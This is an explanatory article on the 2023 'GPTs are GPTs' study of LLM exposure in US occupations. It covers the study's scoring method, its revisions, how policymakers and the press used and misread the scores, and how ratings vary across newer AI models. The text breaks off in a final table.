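# "GPTs are GPTs": how the 2023 study of AI and jobs was revised, used, criticised and tested

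## What the study measured and what the Science version changed

"GPTs are GPTs" estimates how much of the work in American occupations could be done faster with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock posted it as a preprint in March 2023, within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, and published a revised version in the journal *Science* in June 2024. Researchers and policymakers have since used its occupation scores as a standard measure of where AI could change work.

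Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin (the corresponding author) were all at OpenAI when the preprint came out. Rock is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. By 2024 Manning had moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The OpenAI connection is relevant because the company sells the kind of model under study and the hired raters came from its pool of annotators.

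The title plays on two meanings of GPT. In AI, it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model that OpenAI builds. Economists use it for a "general-purpose technology", such as printing or the steam engine, which spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and needs further inventions before it has its full effect. The authors argue that LLMs fit this description. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin, two economists who host the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, that the team took the improvement of LLMs as obvious and concentrated on the other two conditions. For those, they needed to estimate how many kinds of work an LLM could help with, and how many more it could help with once people had built software around it.

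### From tasks to three scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The edition it used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, each tied to an occupation. For example, one task of a gambling cage worker is to cash checks and process credit card advances. The database also has 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", most of them linked to one or more tasks.

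For each task or activity the raters faced one question: would access to an LLM, or to a system built on one, cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality? Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. There are three possible labels:

- **E0, not exposed.** The LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse. Rock's example is flipping a burger.
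- **E1, exposed to an LLM alone.** A worker with nothing more than ChatGPT or a similar plain interface could halve the time. Rock's example is writing an email.
- **E2, exposed only with added software.** The LLM alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would. Image tools fall under this label too.

The authors call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could easily understand it, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated. When they checked the threshold against their own labels, it corresponded closely to whether the LLM could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, so an E1 label means more than that AI is useful for the task.

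It is less clear which LLM the raters were supposed to imagine. The rubric referred to the GPT-3.5 models then available through ChatGPT, but the authors had already seen GPT-4 and acknowledge that it strongly influenced them. Rock later described the ratings as a projection to near-future LLMs.

The study produced two sets of ratings, one from humans and one from GPT-4. For the human set, the authors labelled the activities that clearly need physical strength or dexterity. Contract annotators who had reviewed GPT outputs for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. The annotators knew LLMs well but knew much less about most of the occupations, and they mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. This made some activities hard to rate. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both gambling cage workers, who do it in person,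 and online merchants, who do it at a computer. The team collected extra labels where disagreement was large. They then gave GPT-4 a slightly reworded rubric, tuned to agree with a sample of human labels, and had it label every task with its occupation attached. The two sets broadly agree at the level of occupations, and the authors treat the human set as primary.

The last step turns labels into a score for each occupation. The authors compute three:

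- alpha = share of E1 tasks
- beta = share of E1 tasks + half the share of E2 tasks
- zeta = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. Beta is always midway between alpha and zeta, so it adds no information beyond those two. It is a compromise on how heavily to count software that may not exist yet, and the weight of one half stands in for the extra investment that software requires. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that he likes beta more than his co-authors do.

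In some calculations the authors gave tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and in others they weighted all tasks equally. They report that the choice makes little difference overall, but concede that ignoring how important a task is to a job gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. More fundamentally, they warn that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job tacitly requires. They write that most of the exposure analysis fails if occupations do not really break down into tasks.

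### The 2023 figures

On the human ratings, the average occupation had an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46. An LLM alone could therefore halve the time for about one task in seven, while an LLM plus purpose-built software could do so for nearly half. This gap is the paper's main evidence that LLMs need complementary inventions, as general-purpose technologies do. It is suggestive at best, because the larger number depends on raters judging correctly what software somebody could write.

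The preprint also became known for estimating that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta, which gives E2 tasks half weight, so the share of tasks exposed is a weighted score rather than a count. The ten-task occupation above has six tasks that an LLM could speed up in some way, but it scores 0.4 on beta, so its workers are not counted in the 19%. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks would score 0.5 and just reach the cutoff, although an LLM alone could not halve the time for any of its tasks. The employment statistics behind the percentages also mostly leave out the self-employed, which matters particularly for writers and translators.

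Interpreters and translators had the highest human-rated alpha, at 76.5%, and survey researchers had the highest beta, at 84.4%. Mathematicians scored 100% on zeta, and Rock said Mishkin has received angry emails from some of them. Across the economy, exposure rose with pay and preparation. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the education, experience and training they need. Average beta rose from 0.06 in the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers and floor sanders, to 0.47 in the fourth, then fell to 0.43 in the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that this surprised him, because earlier work had led people to expect automation to reach lower-paid clerical jobs first.

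The authors revised the preprint during 2023, correcting a chart in which they had swapped the labels for human and GPT-4 ratings. More important for readers, they state in the August abstract that they do not predict when LLMs will develop or when people will adopt them. The March abstract had no such statement, and its wording, that 19% of workers "may see at least 50% of their tasks impacted", was easy to mistake for a forecast. Rock was less guarded in conversation with Benzell and Fradkin, telling them that the whole process would probably take a few decades.

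### What changed in *Science*

The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, which has a new subtitle, leads with different numbers. It estimates that LLMs with only "simple interfaces and general training" could affect more than half of the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. Counting current and likely future software that complements LLMs raises that share to just over 46%. Readers who remembered the 19% figure might think the estimate had been cut by a factor of ten or more than doubled.

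Neither happened. The preprint already contained a very similar pair of figures, in the introduction and in the results, where few people quoted them. And the middle figure survived into 2024: a German press report on the *Science* article, heise online's *Study*, gives 80% and 18.5% alongside 1.8% and 46%. Set side by side, the estimates of how much of the economy has about half its tasks exposed, or more, look like this:

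| | LLM alone | Added software at half weight | Added software at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint, workers | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| 2023 preprint, occupations | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| *Science* version, 2024 | 1.8% of jobs | 18.5% of employees | just over 46% of jobs |

The columns correspond to alpha, beta and zeta. The authors state this for the 2023 rows, but in the abstract of the *Science* article they do not name the score, rater or weighting behind 1.8% and 46%, so the placement of those figures in the bottom row is an inference. It is fairly safe for the score, because the descriptions of the two figures fit alpha and zeta and both figures are close to their 2023 counterparts. Human ratings also seem a more likely source than GPT-4's, because GPT-4's labels gave a noticeably higher average zeta in 2023 (0.55, against 0.46 from human labels).

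The weighting is harder to determine. The small drop from 2.3% or 3% to 1.8% could come from treating core and supplemental tasks differently or from using a different unit. "Jobs" might mean occupations or the people in them; the preprint gives the 19% figure for "workers" in its abstract and for "jobs" in its conclusion.

The ten-task occupation, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, would therefore count towards the 46% but not the 1.8% or the 19%. The three figures describe the same work and differ only in their allowance for software. The new pair is more informative because it shows the uncertainty about software, which the single figure of 19% hid in a weight of one half. It also makes the headline depend more on E2, the least certain label.

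The *Science* article gives more prominence to research work. Tech Brew (2024) reported that "scientists and researchers" were the most exposed group of jobs, followed by "technologists", including software engineers and data scientists. The preprint, by contrast, found that occupations that rely heavily on science skills tended to have lower exposure. Both findings can be true because the preprint's regression included other skills, so it compared occupations with similar demands for writing, reading and programming that differed in their need for science. Scientists do a lot of writing and programming, and animal scientists were already among the five most exposed occupations in 2023 on the human alpha and beta ratings.

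*Science* published the article as a Policy Forum, a format for short pieces on policy, rather than as a full research report. Little is public about its review. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin on air that a reviewer had suggested comparing science and research-and-development tasks with other kinds of work. He did not name the journal, but it was probably *Science*, because that version has a new emphasis on researchers. If so, at least one referee influenced the substance of the paper, though this does not show that anyone outside the team checked the ratings.

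Neither version forecasts job losses, though many readers took the exposure scores for a forecast. In the preprint, the authors defined exposure without distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. In the *Science* article, as quoted by Tech Brew, they went a little further and questioned whether anyone can predict if LLMs will help workers or replace them.

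### From occupations to firms

The four authors and Benjamin Labaschin later applied the scores to companies in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025). They combined the scores with data from the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs on how many people 7,894 publicly traded US firms employ in each occupation. A firm's exposure is the average score of its employees' occupations. If 60 of 100 employees work in an occupation with a beta of 0.4 and 40 in one with a beta of 0.1, the firm's beta is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

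The average firm had 17% of its tasks exposed to LLMs alone. The figure rose to 47% when tasks that need added software were counted at half weight, and to 77% when they were counted in full. Technology companies and firms with many AI-skilled employees scored highest, and larger firms scored higher on average than smaller ones. Exposure differed more between the three measures than among firms on any one measure, which Labaschin and colleagues take as a sign that building LLMs into company systems could bring significant productivity gains.

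That pattern is partly a result of how the scores are calculated. Averaging over a workforce evens out the differences between firms, and the gap between the three measures comes from the E2 labels of 2023. The method also gives two firms with the same mix of occupations the same score, even if one has rebuilt its work around LLMs and the other has banned them.

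## How policymakers and the press used the scores, and why exposure is not displacement

The exposure labels are judgements about time saved on tasks, but governments and news outlets mostly wanted to know how many jobs would disappear. Some writers distinguished between the two, while others conflated them within a page.

### What policymakers did with the scores

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the scores most carefully. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) used the task labels to estimate how much of each industry's work AI could speed up. They describe an exposed task as one that a person could do significantly faster with AI, and state that the labels refer to LLMs of 2023, with or without added software. They did not treat exposure as displacement, but they did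 apply American task descriptions to six other countries.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the International Monetary Fund's best-known paper on the subject, cites the 2023 preprint but does not use its scores. Its estimates that AI will touch almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies build on work by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who link AI applications to the abilities that occupations require. The paper lists the preprint among studies finding that many tasks "could be substantially replaced by AI", which Eloundou and her co-authors did not find. On the same page, Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that earlier measures often treat exposure as if it meant substitution. Their own estimates avoid this by adding a separate measure of whether AI is likely to complement workers. They conclude that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies may suffer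 while the rest could benefit.

The US Senate case went much further. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) is a report by minority staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff cite the *Science* article twice. First they paraphrase its 46% figure fairly, with "impacted" as the verb. Then they cite it as a basis for their own method, which worked as follows:

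1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations by whether technology, including machines as well as LLMs, could automate them within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, or fully.
2. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double.
3. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

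The total came to 97 million jobs, including those of 89% of fast food and counter workers and 40% of registered nurses.

For this calculation, the staff borrowed the 2023 study's procedure but not its labels. They asked whether AI could automate a task rather than whether it could save time on it, and they treated a share of tasks as a share of workers, which Eloundou and her co-authors never did. Even if machines could do 40% of what nurses do, hospitals would need 40% fewer nurses only if they wanted no more nursing than before and could combine the remaining tasks into fewer full-time jobs. The staff concede that no one knows what will happen and call their result one potential future. Axios kept the "could" in its headline, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), and mentioned in the article that the analysis came from ChatGPT.

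Other changes of meaning are easier to miss. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the word "exposed" but defines an exposed job as one in which AI could automate at least half of the activities, and uses the *Science* ratings to count such jobs. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, correctly reports that GPT-4 with added software could speed up more than half the tasks of 46% of workers. But one sentence earlier, it says such studies give an upper bound on the tasks that AI could automate as current models spread, which ratings from 2023 cannot do for models of 2026.

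### What the press did

The Decoder, an AI news site, covered the preprint and included the authors' caveat that exposure can mean either help or replacement. The writer mostly uses "affected" and "impacted", but in places he changes "could" to "will", calls jobs that rely on science "less at risk", and says skilled trades "seem to be safe". He also adds his own speculation about what would happen to the trades if LLMs made many office jobs obsolete.

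When the *Science* version appeared in 2024, heise online ran the headline "Scientists, researchers and technologists most at risk from LLMs?" The body of the article uses "affected" instead of "at risk", but then describes 18.5% of employees as facing an LLM "takeover rate" of 50%. The odd phrase may come from the translation from German, but a reader would take it to mean that LLMs could do half of these people's work without them. Tech Brew's coverage of the *Science* paper did include the authors' doubts about predicting replacement.

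### The Cohere Labs review

In June 2026 researchers at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an LLM company that competes with OpenAI, published *AI Exposure Scores*, which traces how the scores spread and identifies three limits (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). The scores describe what an LLM could do in early 2023, they cover American occupations, and they treat a job as a bundle of separable tasks. The researchers argue that these limits compound, so someone applying the scores to British workers in 2026, for example, faces all three at once.

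On the first limit, they find that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen about 26% since GPT-4. The percentage itself means little because the index has no natural zero, but the models have clearly improved, and newer ones given the same rubric produce very different ratings. On the second, researchers outside the United States have to match American occupations to their own country's. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied chatbots in Danish workplaces, could include only occupations with a clean match. O*NET also has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who help build LLMs. On the third, a list of tasks leaves out much of the judgement, trust and tacit knowledge that a job requires.

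Eloundou and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they were measuring what was feasible at the time and would necessarily miss how the impact of LLMs evolved. They also warned that the analysis depends on being able to divide jobs into tasks. Lund and colleagues complain that such warnings were left out as the scores came into wider use.

The policy documents only partly support this. The OECD economists kept the 2023 date, the IMF based its estimates on a different index, and the Senate staff made new ratings. In the IMF and Senate cases, the change in what "exposed" meant did more harm than the age of the scores. Cohere's own summary of the review, *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), also changes the meaning. It defines exposure as an estimate of how many tasks an AI system could plausibly perform, whereas the study asked whether an LLM could halve the time a person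 needs to do a task.

### Why exposed jobs may not disappear

Cost is one reason exposure need not lead to displacement. An employer gains from using an LLM only if the time saved is worth more than the software, checking and reorganisation cost. Eloundou and colleagues note in the preprint that social, economic and regulatory factors could also stop a feasible use from raising productivity or automating anything. Adoption also takes time. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI will spread along the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, and project that between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany will use it in their core business by 2034, depending on the scenario.

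Another reason exposure is not displacement is that tasks depend on one another. Lund and colleagues describe a model by Mert Demirer and co-authors in which work is a chain of steps. In the model, AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps, and firms regroup the rest into new jobs. AI can therefore affect two occupations with equal scores differently, because an exposed step surrounded by unexposed ones is harder to hand over to AI than one in a long run of exposed steps.

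How exposure is distributed within a job also matters. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, contrasts telephone operators, who lost their jobs when automatic switching took over essentially everything they did, with economists, who would have more time for economics if a tool filed their expense reports. In a model he built with three colleagues, higher average exposure lowers demand for an occupation, but concentrating that exposure in a few tasks reduces the loss or even reverses it. Beta does not capture this difference, because an occupation scores 0.5 whether all of its tasks are E2 or half are E1 and half are E0.

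Some jobs also need a person for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the tasks. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most American jurisdictions legally require a human to certify the transcript (Richmond, 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*). Nurses have to be at the bedside and teachers in the classroom, even if an LLM writes their notes and lesson plans.

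Finally, LLMs can increase employment in a service if they lower its price and demand responds strongly enough. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose that LLMs cut the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10% and that its price also falls by 10%. With an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more, and employment rises by 3.5%, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. With an elasticity of −0.5, they buy only 5% more, and employment falls by 5.5%. But labour is rarely the whole cost. If it is half, the price falls by only 5%, and employment falls by about 3% even with an elasticity of −1.5, because 0.9 × 1.075 ≈ 0.97.

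Workers in exposed jobs could still be worse off. Papanikolaou cites his earlier work on American technology and earnings between 1980 and 2010, which found that even when new technology raised demand for an occupation, people already in it often lost earnings, while new entrants gained. If LLMs shift an occupation towards tasks that its current workers cannot do, those workers can lose their jobs even as the occupation grows.

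### From exposure to economic growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In his framework, the increase equals the share of economic activity that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in that share.

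To estimate the share, he started with the Eloundou scores, under which 19.9% of work is exposed. He then assumed that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6% of work. To estimate the saving, he averaged experimental results to get a 27% cut in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying the share by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, a gain of 0.66% over the decade. He lowered this to less than 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and harder ones should yield less.

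Filippucci and colleagues adapted this method and got much larger numbers. They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. They put Acemoglu's equivalent at 0.1. Acemoglu applied his 27% gain to labour alone, while they apply an average gain of 30% to all inputs, which by itself roughly doubles the result. They also expect wider adoption, and in their two faster scenarios they count tasks that need added software. For example, if 40% of work is exposed and half of firms use AI, the gain over a decade would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%, about nine times Acemoglu's.

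Both calculations start from the same task ratings, so most of the disagreement comes from what each adds to them. The 23% is especially uncertain because it comes from a different technology, and Acemoglu's result rises in proportion to it. Neither estimate shows what happens to employment, because firms can use higher productivity to produce more or to employ fewer people.

### OpenAI's own framework

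OpenAI itself moved away from exposure as a guide to job losses in April 2026, when it published Richmond's framework. Richmond calls exposure alone "too blunt" to predict which jobs AI will disrupt first. He adds ratings for human necessity (whether a job needs a person for physical, legal or relational reasons) and demand elasticity (how much more of an occupation's output people would buy if it became cheaper).

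The framework sorts 921 occupations with three questions. If AI cannot do much of the work, the job goes into the group with less immediate change. If it can, but demand would grow enough to absorb the productivity gain, the job may grow. If demand would not grow enough, the result depends on human necessity: jobs that still need a person will reorganise, possibly with fewer workers, and the rest are at higher risk of automation. Richmond then compares the groups with work-related use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025:

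| Group | Share of jobs | Work time exposed on the 2023 labels | Work time exposed and matched by ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| May grow | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

ChatGPT use in the first group is more than three times that in the last, but this is weaker support for the framework than Richmond suggests. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows that ChatGPT use matches about 26% of exposed work in the group at higher risk and 23% in the group with less immediate change. Most of the gap in use was therefore already present in the 2023 exposure labels. Use is also nearly as high in the jobs that may grow as in those at higher risk, so it hardly tests the two new ratings. Unemployment does not yet support the grouping either, because it has risen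 most since early 2024 among people in the jobs with less immediate change.

The new ratings also come from an LLM, GPT-5.4, which Richmond used to judge human necessity and estimate elasticity (though an appendix lists the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for elasticity). To estimate elasticity, the model was given a description of each occupation and asked how much a 10% price cut would change demand over two to three years. Richmond says the results largely agree with published research, but in his example the model estimated a much weaker response for teachers (−0.3 to −0.45) than a published estimate for Wisconsin (−0.72). He acknowledges that elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework and that the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

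The framework still improves on a ranking by exposure, because it states the assumptions anyone needs to get from tasks to jobs. Software developers and data entry keyers both have high exposure, and only an assumption about demand separates them. But the 18% depends on an LLM's guesses about demand and on task labels that were three years old. It also comes from a company with an interest in how people see the effects of its products.

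### Who could cope with losing an exposed job

Sam Manning, one of the four original authors, has since studied what would happen to workers if AI did displace them. With Tomás Aguirre, Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally, he built an index of how well people in each occupation could adapt to losing their jobs. Papanikolaou describes the index as combining workers' savings and other liquid wealth, the density of the area where they live, their age, and how well their skills transfer to other work.

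Adaptive capacity was strongly and positively correlated with exposure. Many of the most exposed occupations employ people with savings and skills that other employers want. Workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity are concentrated in customer service, administrative support and clerical work. A government with limited money for retraining would do better to start with them than with those at the top of the exposure ranking, such as mathematicians.

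The index's reliability depends on how its four components are weighted. Papanikolaou notes that the team either averages them or weights them by how they vary together, when the weights should reflect how much each one protects people who lose their jobs. The index also leaves out housing wealth, the main form of saving for many households. An average for a whole occupation would also miss some of the workers who lose most. Papanikolaou's historical findings show that when technology raised demand for an occupation, the incumbents who lost most included those paid well relative to their peers, perhaps because their skills were specific to the job.

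Manning's study is also a good argument for having exposure scores, because it needed one to identify the clerical workers. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that, because detailed data on how workers and firms use AI do not exist, the scores give an approximation that can help to target support. The think tank also insists that the scores are "not measurements". Lund and colleagues want to keep them as signals of where to look, provided that researchers update them and check them against outcomes. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the preprint gave researchers a list of occupations to watch, long before employment statistics could have produced one. Even a rough ranking is useful for choosing which occupations to survey first, where a mistake does little harm, but deciding who should receive compensation for a lost job requires evidence that the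 job has gone.

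## Whether other AI models and other indices give the same scores

Even a rough ranking is useful only if it does not depend too much on who or what assigned the labels. In the 2023 preprint, Eloundou and her co-authors compared labels assigned by people with labels assigned by GPT-4. Other researchers have since repeated the labelling with newer models and compared the scores with older indices.

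### How well people and GPT-4 agreed

Alpha depends only on whether a task is rated E1, meaning that an LLM alone could halve the time it takes. Eloundou and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 gave the same answer 80.8% of the time, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.223, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

The two figures are compatible because E1 is rare. People gave that label, which marks tasks an LLM could speed up unaided, to about 15% of tasks, and GPT-4 gave it to about 14%. If both had assigned E1 at random at those rates, they would have agreed on E1 for 0.15 × 0.14 ≈ 2% of tasks and on "not E1" for 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 73%, for a total of 75%. The actual agreement of 80.8% implies that both chose E1 for only about 5% of all tasks. So although they used the label about equally often, GPT-4 gave it to only roughly a third of the tasks that people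 had labelled E1.

The other scores do better against the same test:

| Score | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (E1 or not) | 80.8% | about 75% | 0.223 |
| Beta (all three labels) | 65.6% | about 39% | 0.591 |
| Zeta (E0 or not) | 82.1% | about 50% | 0.654 |

Beta has the lowest raw agreement only because the raters had three labels to choose from. People and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on whether an LLM could help at all, but much less on whether a plain chatbot would be enough. That weaker agreement makes alpha less reliable, and alpha is probably the score behind the 1.8% in the *Science* abstract.

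The human and GPT-4 ratings match more closely for whole occupations than for single tasks. An occupation has about 19 tasks on average, so some of the disagreements cancel out. Even so, none of the five occupations with the highest beta on the human ratings, which include survey researchers and interpreters, is in GPT-4's top five, which includes mathematicians and court reporters. On zeta, 15 occupations are fully exposed according to the human ratings and 86 according to GPT-4's.

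Eloundou and colleagues concede that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them well, and that the annotators from OpenAI's alignment work did not represent a diverse range of occupations. GPT-4's ratings depended on the wording, order and examples in the prompt. With a slightly different prompt, its average beta across 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26. People and GPT-4 also tended to have trouble rating the same kinds of task, such as negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions for which law or custom expects human judgement.

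"GPTs are GPTs" treats neither the human ratings nor GPT-4's as the truth. Its main results use the human ratings, but later studies often use GPT-4's, including a well-known study of payroll records. The choice affects the headline estimate of how many workers are exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) puts 27.7% of American workers in occupations with a GPT-4 beta above 0.5, compared with 19% in the preprint. Some of the gap may come from how the two papers weighted tasks, but GPT-4 also gave higher beta scores on average.

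### The same rubric with newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, so an obvious way to update the scores is to give the same rubric to a newer one. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) did this with three newer models and identical tasks in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model rated the tasks, and agreement was as low as 57%.

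The researchers compared the newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, with the original GPT-4, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern. The study is best known for a range of 14% to 51%, but accounts differ on what the range measures. The university's article describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure".

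The university's version is almost certainly right, because 51 divided by 14 is 3.6, the spread in mean exposure that Yin and her co-authors report in their abstract. The university also gives a separate range of 3% to 51% for occupations at "high risk", and the two 51s may explain the mix-up. "Direct" exposure suggests alpha, so "high risk" probably means an alpha of at least a half. The 14% probably comes from the original GPT-4, whose average alpha in 2023 was 0.14.

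If so, newer models may be stricter or more generous raters, but they may also assume a more capable LLM when applying the rubric, which would make some of the rise within the 3.6-fold spread a legitimate update. Progress in AI cannot explain the whole spread, because the newer models also disagree with one another. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. Index.vn's *Why ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude differ on which jobs are most exposed*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that even the closest pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, differed up to 25% of the time.

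Yin and colleagues then used the ratings in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individuals, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. For counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment and another's gave an insignificant rise. Yin's column describes this as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains. That is too strong, because an insignificant rise is compatible with no effect or a small fall. Still, a researcher who used only one of these two raters would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

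Northwestern University also quotes the researchers' more basic objection that the method is circular, because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach. They recommend that anyone using such scores report results from several models. Readers could then see the disagreement between models, but not which model to believe.

### When a difference in level matters

Some of the disagreement between models disappears when their scores are standardised. Economists usually do this before a regression, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If one model scores three occupations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the standardised scores are identical, and so are the estimated effects. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) states formally that a constant difference in level between two raters does not alter regression coefficients on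 standardised scores.

This is correct, but it does not resolve the conflict between the county estimates, because neither a constant shift nor a stretched scale can turn a negative coefficient positive in an ordinary linear regression. The raters' scores must have differed on which places were more exposed, or on the relative sizes of the gaps between places. The university's article quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate".

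Espinal Maya's own data support the same conclusion. The paper has LLMs score tasks from 0 to 100 for how much AI could assist the worker, rather than whether it could halve the time. Scores from two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, correlated at 0.76 on 3,666 tasks. On a set of 114 tasks, scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correlated with those from the two Claude models at only 0.41 and 0.31. In a test of four prompts, the choice of prompt accounted for 22% of the variation in scores and the task for 14%, with the rest unexplained. Espinal Maya still considers the rankings robust, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.45 between scores from the baseline prompt and one of its rewordings.

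The paper also proposes a statistical correction for random errors in a score, which pull its estimated effect towards zero. A researcher with scores from two models can use one set to correct the other, but only if the models' errors are unrelated. Using Sonnet's scores to correct Haiku's raised the wage coefficient from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya recommends pairing models from the same family because their scores correlate strongly, but models from one company are also the most likely to share mistakes.

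Many uses of the scores depend on their level. If every score rises by 0.3, the number of workers above a cutoff changes, and so does Acemoglu's estimate of productivity growth, which is proportional to the exposed share of work. Standardising the scores does not correct either figure.

### Giving the rater evidence

Another remedy is to give the LLM evidence to read before it labels a task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, gathered about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts on what AI can do. For each of 18,796 tasks, a search system found relevant passages, and an LLM read them alongside facts about the occupation, such as how much of the work is face to face. The LLM then chose a label from a rubric updated for 2026 AI agents, which can browse the web and use office software.

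Adding evidence made the labels much steadier. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, altered more than 20% of the labels assigned without evidence but fewer than 1.6% of those assigned with it. Steady labels can still be wrong, so Mouchel and colleagues also took tasks where the labels with and without evidence differed and asked human and LLM judges which was better. They report in their abstract that both kinds of judge preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. In the human test, which covered 200 cases, the majority chose the evidence-based label in 70.1% and the other label in 24.3%. The five human judges were the paper's authors and members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately with one another. But they saw the labels without the explanations, so they could not favour a label because its explanation was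 well sourced.

The later *Who Counts as Exposed?* is a more demanding test by the same three researchers. Mouchel and colleagues ran each of seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with and without the added material. They also dropped pairwise preferences as evidence, because the task sets they had used for these comparisons during development were not random samples.

Adding evidence lowered the scores overall but did not clearly improve the ranking of tasks. The seven models' average task score was 0.465 without the evidence and 0.311 with it, compared with 0.348 for GPT-4 in 2023. The number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million. To test the ranking, the researchers checked how often a task for which people had used Anthropic's Claude scored higher than a task for which they had not. Chance would give 50%. GPT-4's 2023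 labels got 76.6%, and the seven models got 81.3% without the evidence and 79.7% with it. Part of the improvement over GPT-4's labels comes from averaging seven models, which gives a finer scale than three labels. The "evidence" also combines passages, job descriptors and an instruction to break the task into steps, and the design does not separate their effects.

Their most useful finding concerns E2, the label for tasks that need added software. The 2023 GPT-4 ratings put 41.4% of tasks in that class (including those that need image tools), while the newer models with evidence put only 12% to 24% there. Most of them labelled *more* tasks E1 than GPT-4 had. Whether exposure has gone up or down since 2023 therefore depends on how much credit E2 gets:

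| Credit for E2 | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4 ratings of 2023 | Workers above 0.5, seven models with evidence |
|---|---|---|
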